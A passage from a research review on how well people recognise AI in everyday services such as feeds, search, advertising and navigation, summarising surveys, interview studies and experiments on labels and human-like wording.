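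Knowledge varied widely by education and age. Of people with a postgraduate degree, 53% got every question right, compared with 14% of those with no education beyond high school. Among adults under 30, 75% recognised AI in customer service chatbots and 65% in music playlists, compared with 45% and 39% of those aged 65 and over.

Heavy internet users also did better. Of those online "almost constantly", 38% had a perfect score, compared with 6% of those online about once a day or less. This counts against the idea that people stop noticing AI because they are used to it, but doesn't rule it out. Heavy users may also be younger and better educated, which could hide an effect of habit.

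Loakman and Lin (2026) object in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* that Pew's use of a standing panel introduces a substantial response bias. The objection has some merit, since the response rate for the February 2026 survey was only 3%, counting everyone who declined or dropped out since Pew first recruited the panel. People willing to answer regular online surveys probably spend more time on the internet than average, so Pew may overstate how much the public knows. But Pew weights its results to match the population and interviews some people by phone. Loakman and Lin recruited 212 members of the public through channels such as mailing lists, Reddit and a survey-exchange site, which is a weaker basis than Pew's panel for conclusions about a whole country.

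The larger problem for this report is that none of Pew's six questions covered advertising, search or navigation. The question about product recommendations came closest, since recommendations also depend on predicting what a shopper will want.

### Gallup's 36% and 99%

The most quoted figures about unrecognised AI come from a survey of 3,975 American adults by the polling company Gallup and Telescope, an organisation that backs technology projects. The survey ran from 26 November to 4 December 2024. According to Gallup (2025), 36% of people said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week, but 99% had used at least one of six common products that Gallup counts as AI-enabled. Axios' *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows* (2025) lists the six products as navigation apps, virtual assistants, weather apps, streaming services, shopping websites and social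 media.

Gallup concluded that "almost two-thirds" of Americans use AI without knowing it. Some outlets misreported the result. Tech Brew's *Many Americans may not be aware they’re using AI* reports that 64% said they had used products that use AI, when 64% is the share who did not. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* reports that only 36% realise these products use AI, but Gallup tested a different claim.

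Gallup asked about AI use and about the products in separate questions, as Jones explains, so the 36% is a poor measure of how many people recognise AI in any particular service. A person could know that Netflix uses AI to recommend films but answer no, and count as unaware, because they do not think of watching one as using an AI product. Someone who had recently used ChatGPT would answer yes and count as aware, even if they had no idea that a navigation app makes predictions.

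Jones reports that people were less likely to recognise AI in weather apps, maps and streaming services than in assistants like Siri. Ellyn Maese, a researcher at Gallup, told Axios that there was "a lot of confusion" about what is "just a computer program" and what is "truly AI and intelligent", an explanation that resembles the AI effect.

The 99% figure depends on the researchers' definition of AI. Tech Brew quotes it as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence", which is broad enough to cover checking the weather. The figure also includes anyone who opened one of the products, even if they didn't use the part that relies on AI. For example, someone can look up a street on a map without asking for a route, or reorder wool from a shopping site and ignore the recommendations.

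Surveys that define AI narrowly produce very different results. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) found in April 2026 that 50% of Americans had used an AI service in the past week. The research organisation Epoch AI, Ipsos' partner in that poll, now runs a monthly tracker that begins by defining "AI service" as consumer products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini (Epoch AI, 2026). Under that definition, a driver who only follows Google Maps all week would be correct to say they had not used an AI service.

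### Showing people the definition first

Britain's Office for National Statistics shows people a definition with examples before it asks about AI. In June 2026, the examples included chatbots, virtual assistants, face recognition that unlocks a phone, and personalised recommendations for products, music and television. Even so, 33% of the 3,510 participants said they had not knowingly used AI in the past 12 months.

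The share was 66% among people aged 70 and over, many of whom may use none of these things, and 18% among people aged 30 to 49. It is hard to believe that nearly one in five of the younger group went a whole year without a recommendation or a voice assistant, so some were probably using AI without recognising it, even though they had just read the examples. This is better evidence than Gallup's because the respondents and the researchers were using the same definition.

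The ONS asked in which areas of life people had used AI, and the most common answers were work or education (41%), home (27%) and hobbies (23%). The British government's *AI skills for life and work* has a similar breakdown, in which 31% of people who had heard of AI had used it in the past month to learn about things and 30% had used it at home. Neither breakdown has an obvious category for a driver who follows a navigation app to the supermarket.

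People can also believe that AI is everywhere without being able to say where they use it. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports a poll of 2,055 British adults from the same month as the ONS survey. In that poll, 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to, and 42% said they deliberately limited their use of it, which they can only do with the AI they recognise.

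### Advertising, search and navigation

Polls that deal with advertising, search or navigation are scarce, and they mostly measure something next to the point.

In the best-known survey on advertising, conducted in September 2018, Pew Research Center directed American Facebook users to a page in their own accounts listing the interests Facebook had assigned them. VentureBeat's *74 percent of users don’t know Facebook records their ad preferences* gives the sample size as 963. Pew's *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (2019) reports that 59% thought the list reflected their real interests, while 27% thought it was not very or not at all accurate. It also reports that 51% were uncomfortable that Facebook had made such a list.

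Pew Research Center also found that 74% of users had not known the list existed before Pew showed them the page. These users could still have known that Facebook selects advertisements, since someone can notice that yarn advertisements follow a search for yarn without ever coming across the page. But the result weakens the case for secrecy as the main cause of low awareness, because Pew describes the page as relatively easy to find.

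More people knew that software selects the posts in their feed. Tameez (2021) describes an August 2020 University of Texas at Austin survey of 1,010 American adults, in which 58% knew that an algorithm picks stories that might interest Facebook users. The researchers asked about an algorithm, not AI, so the result measures algorithm awareness, or whether people know that software chooses what they see.

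Norway has some of the most detailed research on this kind of awareness. *To be or not to be algorithm aware* (Gran, Booth and Bucher, 2020) examines whether differences in awareness among Norwegian internet users amount to a new digital divide. A later chapter, *Kjennskap til algoritmer* (Gran, Booth and Bucher, 2021), treats knowledge of algorithms as a "meta-skill" and compares population surveys from 2016 and 2018. Pew's quiz is consistent with the idea of a divide, since knowledge of AI rose steeply with education and income. The Norwegian comparison is a rare case of researchers measuring awareness twice, but both surveys took place years before ChatGPT.

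In search, pollsters have asked about AI summaries and not about the ranking of links. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of American adults read the summaries, 30% did not and 10% were unsure. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covers six countries, where 54% of people on average had seen an AI-generated answer to a search in the past week:

| Country | Saw an AI search answer in the past week |
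|---|---|
| Argentina | 70% |
| United Kingdom | 64% |
| United States | 61% |
| France | 29% |

Google had not launched AI Overviews in France at the time, so the French respondents must have seen AI answers from other companies or mistaken something else for AI, such as the short extracts that search engines have long copied from web pages. Self-reports can therefore be wrong in both directions, since some people may miss AI and others may see it where there is none.

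About half of those who had seen AI answers trusted them. A third said they consistently clicked through to the sources, and 28% rarely or never did. People evidently can recognise AI inside a search engine when the page labels it. None of these polls measured whether people know that learned models also order the unlabelled links below.

The Reuters Institute also found that 59% of people aged 18 to 24 in the six countries had used generative AI in the past week, compared with 20% of those aged 55 and over. ChatGPT accounted for most of that gap. The difference between age groups was minimal for Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI, probably because people come across them in software they already use.

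Navigation has the least survey evidence. Besides Gallup's finding that people were less likely to recognise AI in maps, there is a 2026 survey by the consultancy EY that included 1,000 people in the United Kingdom. *UK consumers use AI widely but trust lags, EY finds* (Mitchell, 2026) lists route planning among the uses of AI that UK respondents reported. Some may have meant following a navigation app's route, and others asking a chatbot to plan a road trip.

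A better survey would ask drivers what their navigation app bases its arrival time on, with answers such as speed limits, a fixed timetable or the recorded speeds of other drivers. Asking separately whether they would call that AI would show how many know about the prediction but don't use the term "AI" for it.

### Before and after ChatGPT

Americans have heard more about AI since ChatGPT's release. The share who had heard or read "a lot" about it rose from 26% in December 2022 to 48% in February 2026, according to Gottfried and colleagues. The share who had heard at least a little about chatbots rose from 72% in August 2024 to 87%. In the six countries the Reuters Institute studied, 90% of people had heard of at least one of 13 AI tools in 2025, up from 78% a year earlier.

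Understanding of AI may have improved too. The ONS reported that 72% of British adults could at least partly explain AI in May 2023, compared with 56% in the summer of 2022. But the two figures come from different surveys, and someone can explain AI fairly well without knowing that it sorts their email.

No repeated survey question shows whether awareness of embedded AI rose or fell after 2022. The closest is one that the polling company Ipsos has asked in many countries every year since then. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) charts how many people agreed with the statement "I know which types of products and services use artificial intelligence". Their answers measure confidence rather than knowledge, because a person who believes that only chatbots use AI can agree, while an engineer who knows how many products use it might hesitate. Attitudes to AI in general changed suddenly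 between Ipsos's 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT arrived, and have changed little since, according to the Social Science Research Council's *The Ipsos AI Monitor 2026* (2026).

In December 2022, 27% of Americans told Pew they interacted with AI at least several times a day. ChatGPT was two weeks old, so most of them must have been thinking of other kinds of AI. By February 2026, between 20% and 36% would have given the same answer without counting chatbots. The share would be 20% if none of the frequent chatbot users noticed other AI that often, and 36% if all of them did. The 2022 figure falls inside that range, so awareness of other AI could have risen or fallen.

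These polls also don't show that chatbots caused people to overlook embedded systems. Most Facebook users didn't know about their advertising profiles in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Pew didn't ask what type of AI first comes to mind until 2026, so no earlier result shows whether chatbots displaced search engines, robots or something else.

If attention to chatbots makes people less aware of other AI, heavy chatbot users should recognise fewer embedded uses than similar people who don't use chatbots heavily. The closest evidence suggests the opposite, since people who had heard more about AI generally scored higher on Pew Research Center's December 2022 quiz. But an interest in technology could explain both why they had heard more and why they scored higher, and most of what Americans have heard about chatbots came after that quiz.

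## What users call AI and what they call an algorithm

Polls about AI can miss people who know a system by another name. Interviews are less prone to this problem because people can describe a system in their own words. In the interviews below, people often used "AI" for chatbots and "the algorithm" for the software behind social media.

### Copilot and TikTok

In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot in a sidebar of the Edge browser. The participants had used other chatbots or voice assistants, but not Copilot. Each looked up the benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient and planned a weekend trip with a museum and a restaurant, thinking aloud throughout.

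All 20 interviewees considered Copilot a clear example of AI. But many were puzzled when the interviewers asked where AI might be used similarly on other platforms, for example "how might AI be used when you're looking for cafes on Instagram?" Apart from a few who already knew about machine learning, they gave vague answers. One thought AI and large language models were the same. Others saw AI as broader than language models but still new, and one associated it with a device, saying it was "on my phone, not on my laptop".

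Participants could be much more specific about social media when they used their own word, "algorithm". One explained that TikTok has "an algorithm" that tracks which videos they interact with and which places they follow, so "it kind of does it for you", whereas with Copilot they had to type in all those details. Participants commonly complained that Copilot didn't have enough information about them to make good recommendations. They therefore associated learning from past behaviour with "the algorithm" more than with "AI".

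Seymour and colleagues conclude that the way people interact with a system strongly influences whether they notice its machine learning. Someone who uses Copilot to find a café has to write a request and read a reply. TikTok learns from videos people were going to watch anyway, so they never have to ask its model for anything.

This is plausible, but the interviews can't separate the effect of conversation from the effect of the label, since companies also market chatbots as AI. Interviewers also seem to have asked the Instagram question after participants used Copilot, which may have made them think of AI as a chatbot. The paper does not give the number of participants who were puzzled.

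The sample was narrow too. All 20 participants came from King's College London, 17 were women, and the average age was 25. Older people who rarely use TikTok may not talk about "the algorithm" at all. Some participants listed Bard, the old name of Google's Gemini, among the chatbots they had used, so the interviews probably took place around 2023 or 2024.

Participants could recognise Copilot as AI without understanding it well. Most thought it ran a web search and summarised the results, which is roughly correct, but they trusted its citations, usually without opening them. One participant asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and assumed a cited page was reliable because it came from a health service. The page was on the website of a training course called Sage and Thyme and was about how to talk to people in distress.

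### Asking about machine learning instead

West, Cagiltay and colleagues (2025), in *Impressively Scary*, got much clearer answers about social media. They interviewed 21 American adults, first about the apps they used and then about machine learning, or AI if a participant hadn't heard of machine learning. All the participants believed the apps learned from what they did, such as liking posts and following accounts. They mostly assumed the companies used this information for advertisements and recommendations.

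The order of the questions meant these participants were already thinking about social media, which may explain part of the difference from the London interviews. They were also well educated, with 12 of the 21 holding a master's degree or a doctorate.

They knew much less about models that analyse pictures on the phone. West and colleagues had reverse-engineered the Instagram and TikTok apps and found such models in both. TikTok's model estimated a person's age and gender whenever the app's camera was open, even with no filter switched on. Instagram's model scored a photo for more than 500 concepts as soon as the user selected it for a short video. The researchers could not tell what either company did with the results.

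"I just thought the camera just looked at you," one participant said. Participants who had seen advertisements match their interests could work out that software was choosing the ads, but nothing on the screen revealed the camera models.

### Facebook users who didn't know about the filter

Some people have no name for a system because they don't know it exists. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, tested this with 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. The sessions ran from April to November 2013, according to Social Science Space. The researchers asked participants to imagine that a friend called Sarah had shared a public post, then asked whether it would appear in their feed. This way, the researchers could find out what people knew without using the words "algorithm" or "AI".

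Facebook's software showed each user only some of their friends' posts, but 25 of the 40 participants (62.5%) did not know this. They thought they missed posts because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. The researchers then showed participants two columns, one with all their friends' posts and the other with only the posts Facebook had put in their feed.

Many users were surprised, and some were angry. One compared it to waking up in "the Matrix". Eleven discovered they had been wrong about particular friends. Seven of these had assumed the friends never posted, and a few had thought friends had left Facebook. One said of a friend's silence, "I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to that person."

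Most of the anger faded during the session. Participants saw that many of the hidden posts were birthday greetings or exchanges between other people, and 21 came to appreciate the filter. When the researchers let participants change Facebook's choices, participants moved an average of 17% of sampled posts between "shown" and "hidden". They were less happy with how often Facebook showed them particular people, and moved 43% of their friends to a different category.

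Two to six months later, 30 participants answered a follow-up email. Of these, 24 were at least as satisfied with their feed as before, and 21 had begun trying to influence it, for example by choosing more carefully which posts to like. One had stopped using Facebook because she felt she was "being lied to".

The 15 people who already knew about the filter visited Facebook 27 times a day on average, compared with 7 for the others, although they had not joined noticeably earlier. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filter, and they mentioned that Facebook showed managers how many people each post had reached. This fits Star and Ruhleder's view that people who work on a system see more of it than people who only use it. However, people who were already curious about Facebook may also have been more likely to run a page.

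Another study from 2015 seems to contradict these results. *The algorithmic imaginary* (Bucher, 2016) reports that Emilee Rader and Rebecca Gray surveyed 464 Facebook users and found that 75% did not think they saw everything their friends posted. Some of the difference may come from the question, because someone who didn't know about a filter could give the same answer if they thought they missed posts by scrolling too fast.

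### How people notice "the Facebook algorithm"

Between October 2014 and June 2015, Bucher searched Twitter for phrases such as "Facebook algorithm" to find people who had already noticed the software, then interviewed 25 of them. They all knew the word "algorithm", so the interviews can't show how common it was, but they do show what people used it for.

Some users applied the word "algorithm" to advertising. A woman Bucher calls Jessa had been sleeping on an air mattress in a temporary flat when Facebook showed her an advertisement for air mattresses. She asked on Twitter how "the Facebook algorithm" knew. Another woman, Kayla, had posted about being broke and single and had looked at nursery decorations for a friend's baby shower. Facebook suggested dating and pregnancy apps together, and she tweeted that it seemed to think she was "pregnant, single, broke and should lose weight".

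Bucher's interviewees generally noticed the algorithm when it was wrong or felt uncannily accurate. This partly supports the idea that infrastructure becomes visible when it breaks down. But Kayla noticed because the suggestions implied something about her life. People may more easily overlook errors such as an arrival time that is five minutes off, because it implies nothing about the driver.

These tweets also complicate the AI effect, because people were already calling Facebook's software "the algorithm" eight years before ChatGPT. The press may have helped establish the word. According to *L'algorithme* (2024), a French paper on how to define the term for teaching, journalists use it loosely, often for social networks, shopping sites and surveillance. Many users may therefore have learned to call these systems "algorithms" without ever having called them "AI".

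### Folk theories

Many of Bucher's interviewees had detailed ideas about how Facebook worked. Researchers call such informal accounts folk theories. One, a musician, believed that a post would sink if it did not attract likes and comments in its first ten minutes. He chose the day and wording of his posts accordingly, although he said he had "no clue what the actual algorithm is". *First I 'like' it, then I hide it* (Kirlik, Karahalios and colleagues, 2016) identifies ten folk theories from interviews with 40 Facebook users.

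A folk theory can be useful even if it leaves out most of the details. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) proposes that people can predict what a complicated feed will show if its behaviour matches a simple idea that comes to mind easily. The experiment used only political posts and a ranking algorithm that never changed, which makes prediction easier than on a real platform. The paper also notes that people often need to understand how an algorithm works to notice when it fails.

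People have folk theories about search engines too. For *Investigating searchers' mental models to inform search explanations* (2019), Thomas, von Billerbeck and colleagues surveyed more than 400 people and interviewed 11. Participants understood that a page's popularity, the wording of a query and personalisation affect the results. They knew little about how recency and variety affect them, and had mistaken ideas about paying for a higher rank. They were familiar with ranking concepts that the results page already pointed out, such as advertisements marked "ad" and query words in bold. This suggests that short labels can help.

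Participants in the Copilot study applied similar ideas to a chatbot. They thought Copilot chose information by popularity, though they disagreed about whether that meant clicks, search rank or how often a fact appeared online. Some suspected that companies could pay to be cited.

Navigation is largely missing from this research. Barancová (2020) notes in *Google, what are algorithms?* that most work on people's theories of algorithms has dealt with social media feeds. Drivers may also have their own theories about how navigation apps estimate arrival times, but none of these studies asked them.

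### What app reviews can measure

Interviews with 20 or 40 people can't show how common a belief is. *The AI Invisibility Effect* (Kraishan, 2026) tried to study awareness on a larger scale, using 1,484,633 reviews of 422 apps from Apple's and Google's app stores. The paper classes 200 of the apps (47.4%) as having AI features, but only 11.9% of reviews mentioned AI. Kraishan concludes that AI features often go unrecognised.

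The two percentages are not directly comparable, because one is a share of apps and the other a share of reviews. About half of the reviews were for apps in the control group, which supposedly had no AI to mention. The more relevant figures are these:

| Reviews of | Share that mentioned AI |
|---|---|
| Apps classed as having AI | 23.7% |
| Control apps | 0.8% |

More than three-quarters of the reviews of AI apps did not mention AI, but the reviewers may still have known that the apps used it. People write reviews to complain about a crash or praise a feature. Someone complaining that ChatGPT's app keeps logging them out might never use the word "AI" because it is too obvious to mention.

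The search could also miss people who use another name for AI. Kraishan searched for 74 terms, and the examples in the paper include "machine learning", "GPT" and "smart reply" but not "algorithm". If "algorithm" was not on the list, a reviewer who complained that the algorithm kept showing the same videos would count as not mentioning AI. The list also produced false matches. "Smart" appeared in 15.2% of the reviews that counted as mentioning AI and "bot" in 18.3%, although a reviewer might call a layout smart or complain about bots in a game.

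The division between AI apps and control apps is doubtful too. Kraishan classified apps by looking for AI in their descriptions, release notes, news reports and developers' announcements, so an app could end up in the control group if its developer used machine learning without publicizing it. All the apps were popular and free, and many free apps carry advertisements that a click model may have chosen. The control group even includes apps in the "assistant" category, which Kraishan describes as mainly AI chatbots and virtual assistants.

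The reported size of the dataset is a more basic problem. Kraishan reports collecting at most 1,000 reviews per app, which would give no more than 422,000 reviews, or 844,000 if the limit applied separately in each store. The reported total is 1,484,633, an average of 3,518 per app. The paper does not explain the difference.

The paper's star ratings are also inconsistent. Kraishan reports that AI apps averaged 3.28 stars and control apps 3.87, but combining the paper's figures for each category of app gives about 3.71 for AI apps and 3.30 for control apps, which reverses the result. This casts doubt on Kraishan's claim that people rate AI features badly mainly when they recognise them.

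The reviews offer weak evidence about what people mean by AI when nobody has asked them. Judging by the topic labels, about half of the reviews that mentioned AI were about chatbots, assistants or conversation. But Kraishan's search terms included the names of chatbots, which would have raised that share. Kraishan acknowledges that interviews or diaries would be needed to tell whether people are unaware of AI features, call them something else or don't care.

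### What a "no" in a poll can mean

The participant who explained how TikTok learns from viewing habits might tell a pollster that they had used no AI that day. A Facebook user who thought the feed showed everything might say the same, though only the TikTok user knows roughly what the system learns from.

Polls about AI in everyday services therefore probably understate how much people know about social media and personalised advertising. The interviews are too few and too unrepresentative to show by how much. They also don't provide evidence that people know as much about navigation, where the software that predicts an arrival time has no name as familiar as "the algorithm".

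Knowing what a system does also matters more than what people call it. The person who thought a friend had become distant needed to know that Facebook was hiding the friend's posts, not that it used AI. Most people in that study who replied to the follow-up had changed how they used Facebook after learning about the filter.

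## Experiments on what names and human-like language change

The Londoners who called Copilot "AI" and TikTok's software "an algorithm" were talking about very different products, so their interviews can't show how much the word itself matters. Researchers can test this by describing the same system to everyone and randomly assigning the name each person sees.

### Changing only the name

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, ran two such experiments, mostly with people in the United Kingdom. In the first, 397 people each saw one of ten names and rated whatever it brought to mind on scales from 1 to 5. They received no description of what the system did. These are the average ratings for five of the names:

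| Name | Familiar | Complex | Human-like | Capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.98 | 3.76 | 2.39 | 4.01 |
| Algorithm | 3.26 | 3.66 | 1.97 | 3.74 |
| Computer program | 3.80 | 3.51 | 1.76 | 4.10 |
| Automated system | 3.46 | 3.19 | 1.82 | 3.71 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 2.29 | 3.68 | 1.93 | 3.44 |

People thought "artificial intelligence" was more human-like and more capable than an "algorithm", but about as complex. The difference in capability was about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual answers vary), which researchers usually consider a medium-sized effect. The human-like rating for "artificial intelligence" was still below the midpoint of 3, so on average people disagreed that it had things like intentions and desires.

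The name made no significant difference when the same people judged how well the system would do 13 tasks, including recommending products to shoppers, compared with a human. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison may have led people to treat every name as "not a human". The experiment also had only about 40 people per name, so it could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a point.

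In the second experiment, 622 people read a short story about an employee called Chris. In one version, a system evaluated Chris's work from recordings of customer calls. In the other, it told Chris which machine part to check. The story called the system by one of six names or replaced it with a human manager, and people rated the decision's fairness and their trust in it from 1 to 7:

| Decision-maker | Fairness, evaluating work | Trust, evaluating work | Fairness, assigning work | Trust, assigning work |
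|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 5.80 | 4.61 | 5.96 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 3.67 | 5.56 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 5.73 | 4.73 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 2.66 | 5.91 | 5.28 |
| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 2.48 | 5.62 | 4.94 |

When the system evaluated Chris's work, "artificial intelligence" got the lowest ratings. Calling it an "algorithm" raised both ratings by nearly half a standard deviation, and calling it a "sophisticated statistical model" raised trust by about one standard deviation. But "sophisticated statistical model" got the lowest ratings when the system assigned work, so none of the names was the most trusted in every case. The name had no significant effect on a longer questionnaire about whether the procedure was just.

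The task mattered much more than the name. The fairness rating for "artificial intelligence" rose from 3.00 to 5.62 when the system assigned work instead of evaluating it. Choosing a route is probably more like assigning a machine part than judging an employee, so renaming a navigation app's software might change little.

These experiments also took place before ChatGPT was released. People may now think of a chatbot more often when they hear "artificial intelligence", which could change how familiar or human-like AI seems to them.

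Shoppers seem to respond to the name too. Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024) describes experiments led by marketing researcher Mesut Cicek. In one, people read descriptions of smart televisions that differed only in whether they included the term "artificial intelligence". Across the experiments, products described as using AI were less popular, which Cicek attributes to lower emotional trust. The effect was stronger for products that people considered risky.

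Neither the university's announcement nor Rogelberg (2024), in *Why do I need AI in my coffee maker?*, gives the size of the effect. Rogelberg reports about 200 participants, but it is unclear whether that covers all the experiments. Rogelberg also says the comparison was between "AI-powered" and "high tech". If "high tech" makes a product more attractive, some of the gap would come from that phrase rather than from a dislike of AI.

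The result suggests a commercial reason to leave the "AI" label off a product. That reason is weaker for search and navigation, because people don't buy a ranked list or an arrival time, and most already use the service. The participants also only said what they would buy. Companies such as Apple evidently expect the label to help sales.

### Human-like wording

Writers often describe AI as if it thinks or decides, and critics worry that this misleads readers. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, using articles about large language models and articles about recommendation systems. Recommendation systems are machine learning embedded in other products, so this experiment is more relevant than most to the systems behind advertising and search.

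In the main comparison, 718 people in the United States each read seven or eight pages about one of the two technologies, in either human-like or plain language. The human-like version called recommendation systems "smart engines" that make predictions, while the plain version called them "complex sets of algorithms" that companies use to make predictions. Before and after reading, people answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

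Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses explain the data. A Bayes factor of 5 for "no effect" means that the results are five times as likely if the wording has no effect as they are under the alternative that it has one. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this can separate evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence. The table counts the results for 13 outcomes:

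| Comparison | Evidence for no effect | Inconclusive | Evidence for an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like and plain wording, both technologies | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Human-like and plain wording, language models | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Human-like and plain wording, recommendation systems | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Difference between the two technologies | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Human-like wording therefore had little or no immediate effect on these opinions. The one exception was weak evidence that, among people who read about language models, it changed views on whether AI could match human teachers. There was no evidence that the effect differed between language models and recommendation systems, but most of those comparisons were inconclusive.

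People did change their minds when the articles were more alarming. Another 97 people read warnings about catastrophic risks from AI, and their view of AI's effect on society became much more negative, with a Bayes factor of 147,324 for a change. They also lost confidence in safety testing, but that result is less certain because the questions before and after reading were different.

All the opinion questions were about AI in general or about conspicuous uses of it, such as AI doctors. None covered whether a recommendation system learns from clicks or counts as AI. The data are public, so researchers could check whether reading about recommendation systems changed people's general views differently from reading about language models. That comparison would still not show what people know about advertising or navigation.

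An earlier experiment also found little overall effect of human-like wording. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people eight pairs of fictional products and asked which product in each pair they would trust more. One product in each pair, chosen at random, had a human-like description and the other had a plain one. Across nearly 5,000 choices about products for their own use, people picked the one with the human-like description 51% of the time, which is not clearly different from an even split.

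Recommendation systems were one of the exceptions. People picked the human-like description 56% of the time, with 57% in the first of two rounds and 54% in the second. The second-round result could easily have been chance, and testing eight pairs also makes it more likely that at least one will show a difference by luck. People often mentioned the stakes when explaining their choices. One person preferred a product that recommended hobbies because a mistake about hobbies would matter less than one about money.

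Changing what people hear about AI had more effect than changing the wording. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 Americans to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. The videos presented language models as machines, tools or companions. People then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7:

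| Type of capacity | After the companion video | All other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as reasoning | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. The overall effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so people were not just repeating what they had heard. A second experiment with 604 people found the same pattern nine months later.

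But seeing more of a mind in language models did not make people rely on them more. In the second experiment, participants answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional model. They agreed with the model 77% of the time after the companion video and 76% after no video. In the first experiment, people trusted language models' output less after the companion video than after the tool video.

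The effect also weakened with use. Among people who saw the companion video, those who had already worked through the model's answers rated its cognitive capacities at 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who had not. This difference was only just statistically significant, and the researchers had deliberately made half the answers wrong and half inconsistent, so the model seemed unusually unreliable. Still, the result casts doubt on whether the effect of a five-minute video would last through months of ordinary use.

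### Human-like conversation

People usually learn about chatbots by talking to them rather than reading about them. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues had 2,400 people in six countries chat with a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers varied the chatbot's presentation, including whether it had a human name, an informal tone and varying response times. They also varied its sociability, such as whether it expressed warmth and asked personal follow-up questions.

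The more human presentation raised ratings of how human-like the chatbot seemed by 0.20 points on a five-point scale, and sociability raised them by 0.18. Using both raised them by 0.39, almost exactly the sum. Neither changed how intelligent, competent or conscious people thought the chatbot was.

The more human chatbot held people's attention better, and they sent it more messages, by a quarter of a standard deviation. But they did not trust it more in a game where they decided how many points to entrust to the chatbot. The difference in trust was 0.002 standard deviations, and further tests found good evidence that any real effect was small. Results varied by country, with some signs of greater trust in Brazil and less in Japan, but each version had only about 100 participants per country.

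This is fairly strong evidence that a warmer style does not make people think a chatbot is more capable. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of conversation itself, because every participant had a conversation. In an earlier study of 1,100 people in ten countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that after about four minutes, 90% rated a chatbot as at least somewhat intelligent and 75% as at least somewhat conscious. Conversation may already have produced much of that impression, so a friendlier tone could add little. We can't tell without a group that used the same model some other way.

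The survey scales may also have prompted some of these ideas. When the researchers asked in an open question what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% of people mentioned how the conversation flowed and 23% mentioned its response speed. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. This supports the view that people respond to conversational cues, but it doesn't mean those cues alone convince them a machine has a mind.

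Allu and Kagan compared a chat window with a search form, but they reported how well people found events, not how intelligent the tool seemed.

### From one answer to other systems

A good answer from a chatbot could lead people to expect more from AI everywhere, including in search and navigation. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, tested the narrower question of whether seeing a language model answer one question changes how well people expect the same model to answer another. People first estimated how likely the model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 types of task.

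When the researchers paired questions at random, most people did not change their estimate. They therefore began choosing pairs that were more likely to change people's minds, so the full dataset overstates how often people generalise. A model trained on the results predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. It also predicted that a correct answer about a television comedy would do little to change people's expectations about arithmetic.

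People could still generalise too far when two questions seemed related. For example, some became more confident that a model could do basic arithmetic after it answered an economics question correctly, but it got the arithmetic wrong. Vafa and colleagues measured how well people's expectations matched each model's real performance with this score:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here b is a person's estimated probability that the model will be right, y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and α sets how much wrong answers count. With α at 99, someone who was 50% sure of a wrong answer scores 49.5, and someone who was 90% sure scores 9.9.

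GPT-4, the most capable model they tested, had the best average score when right and wrong answers counted equally. It had the worst when α was 99, because its successes made people too confident about questions it would get wrong. Even then, it scored only slightly below the best model, at 0.379 compared with 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers calculated these scores using a model's predictions of people's beliefs.

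If a model's answer about television doesn't change what people expect of the same model in arithmetic, it seems unlikely to change what they believe about a navigation app. But the participants saw only one answer at a time. Someone who uses a chatbot every day for a year sees thousands of answers, along with news stories and advertisements that call the chatbot AI, and this could gradually change what "AI" means to them.

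### An experiment on chatbot use

None of these experiments varied how much people used chatbots and then measured what they believed about advertising, search and navigation. A researcher could recruit people who rarely use chatbots and randomly give half of them free access to one, with weekly tasks, for three months. Everyone would then answer questions about what determines the order of search results, the choice of advertisements and the arrival time a navigation app shows. The researcher would ask which of these systems they would call AI only at the end, so that the word could not influence the earlier answers.

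If chatbots crowd out other kinds of AI in people's minds, the group with chatbot access should be less likely to call embedded systems AI. If using a chatbot makes people more curious about machine learning, that group should be better at explaining how embedded systems work. Both could happen at once, so the experiment needs both sets of questions.

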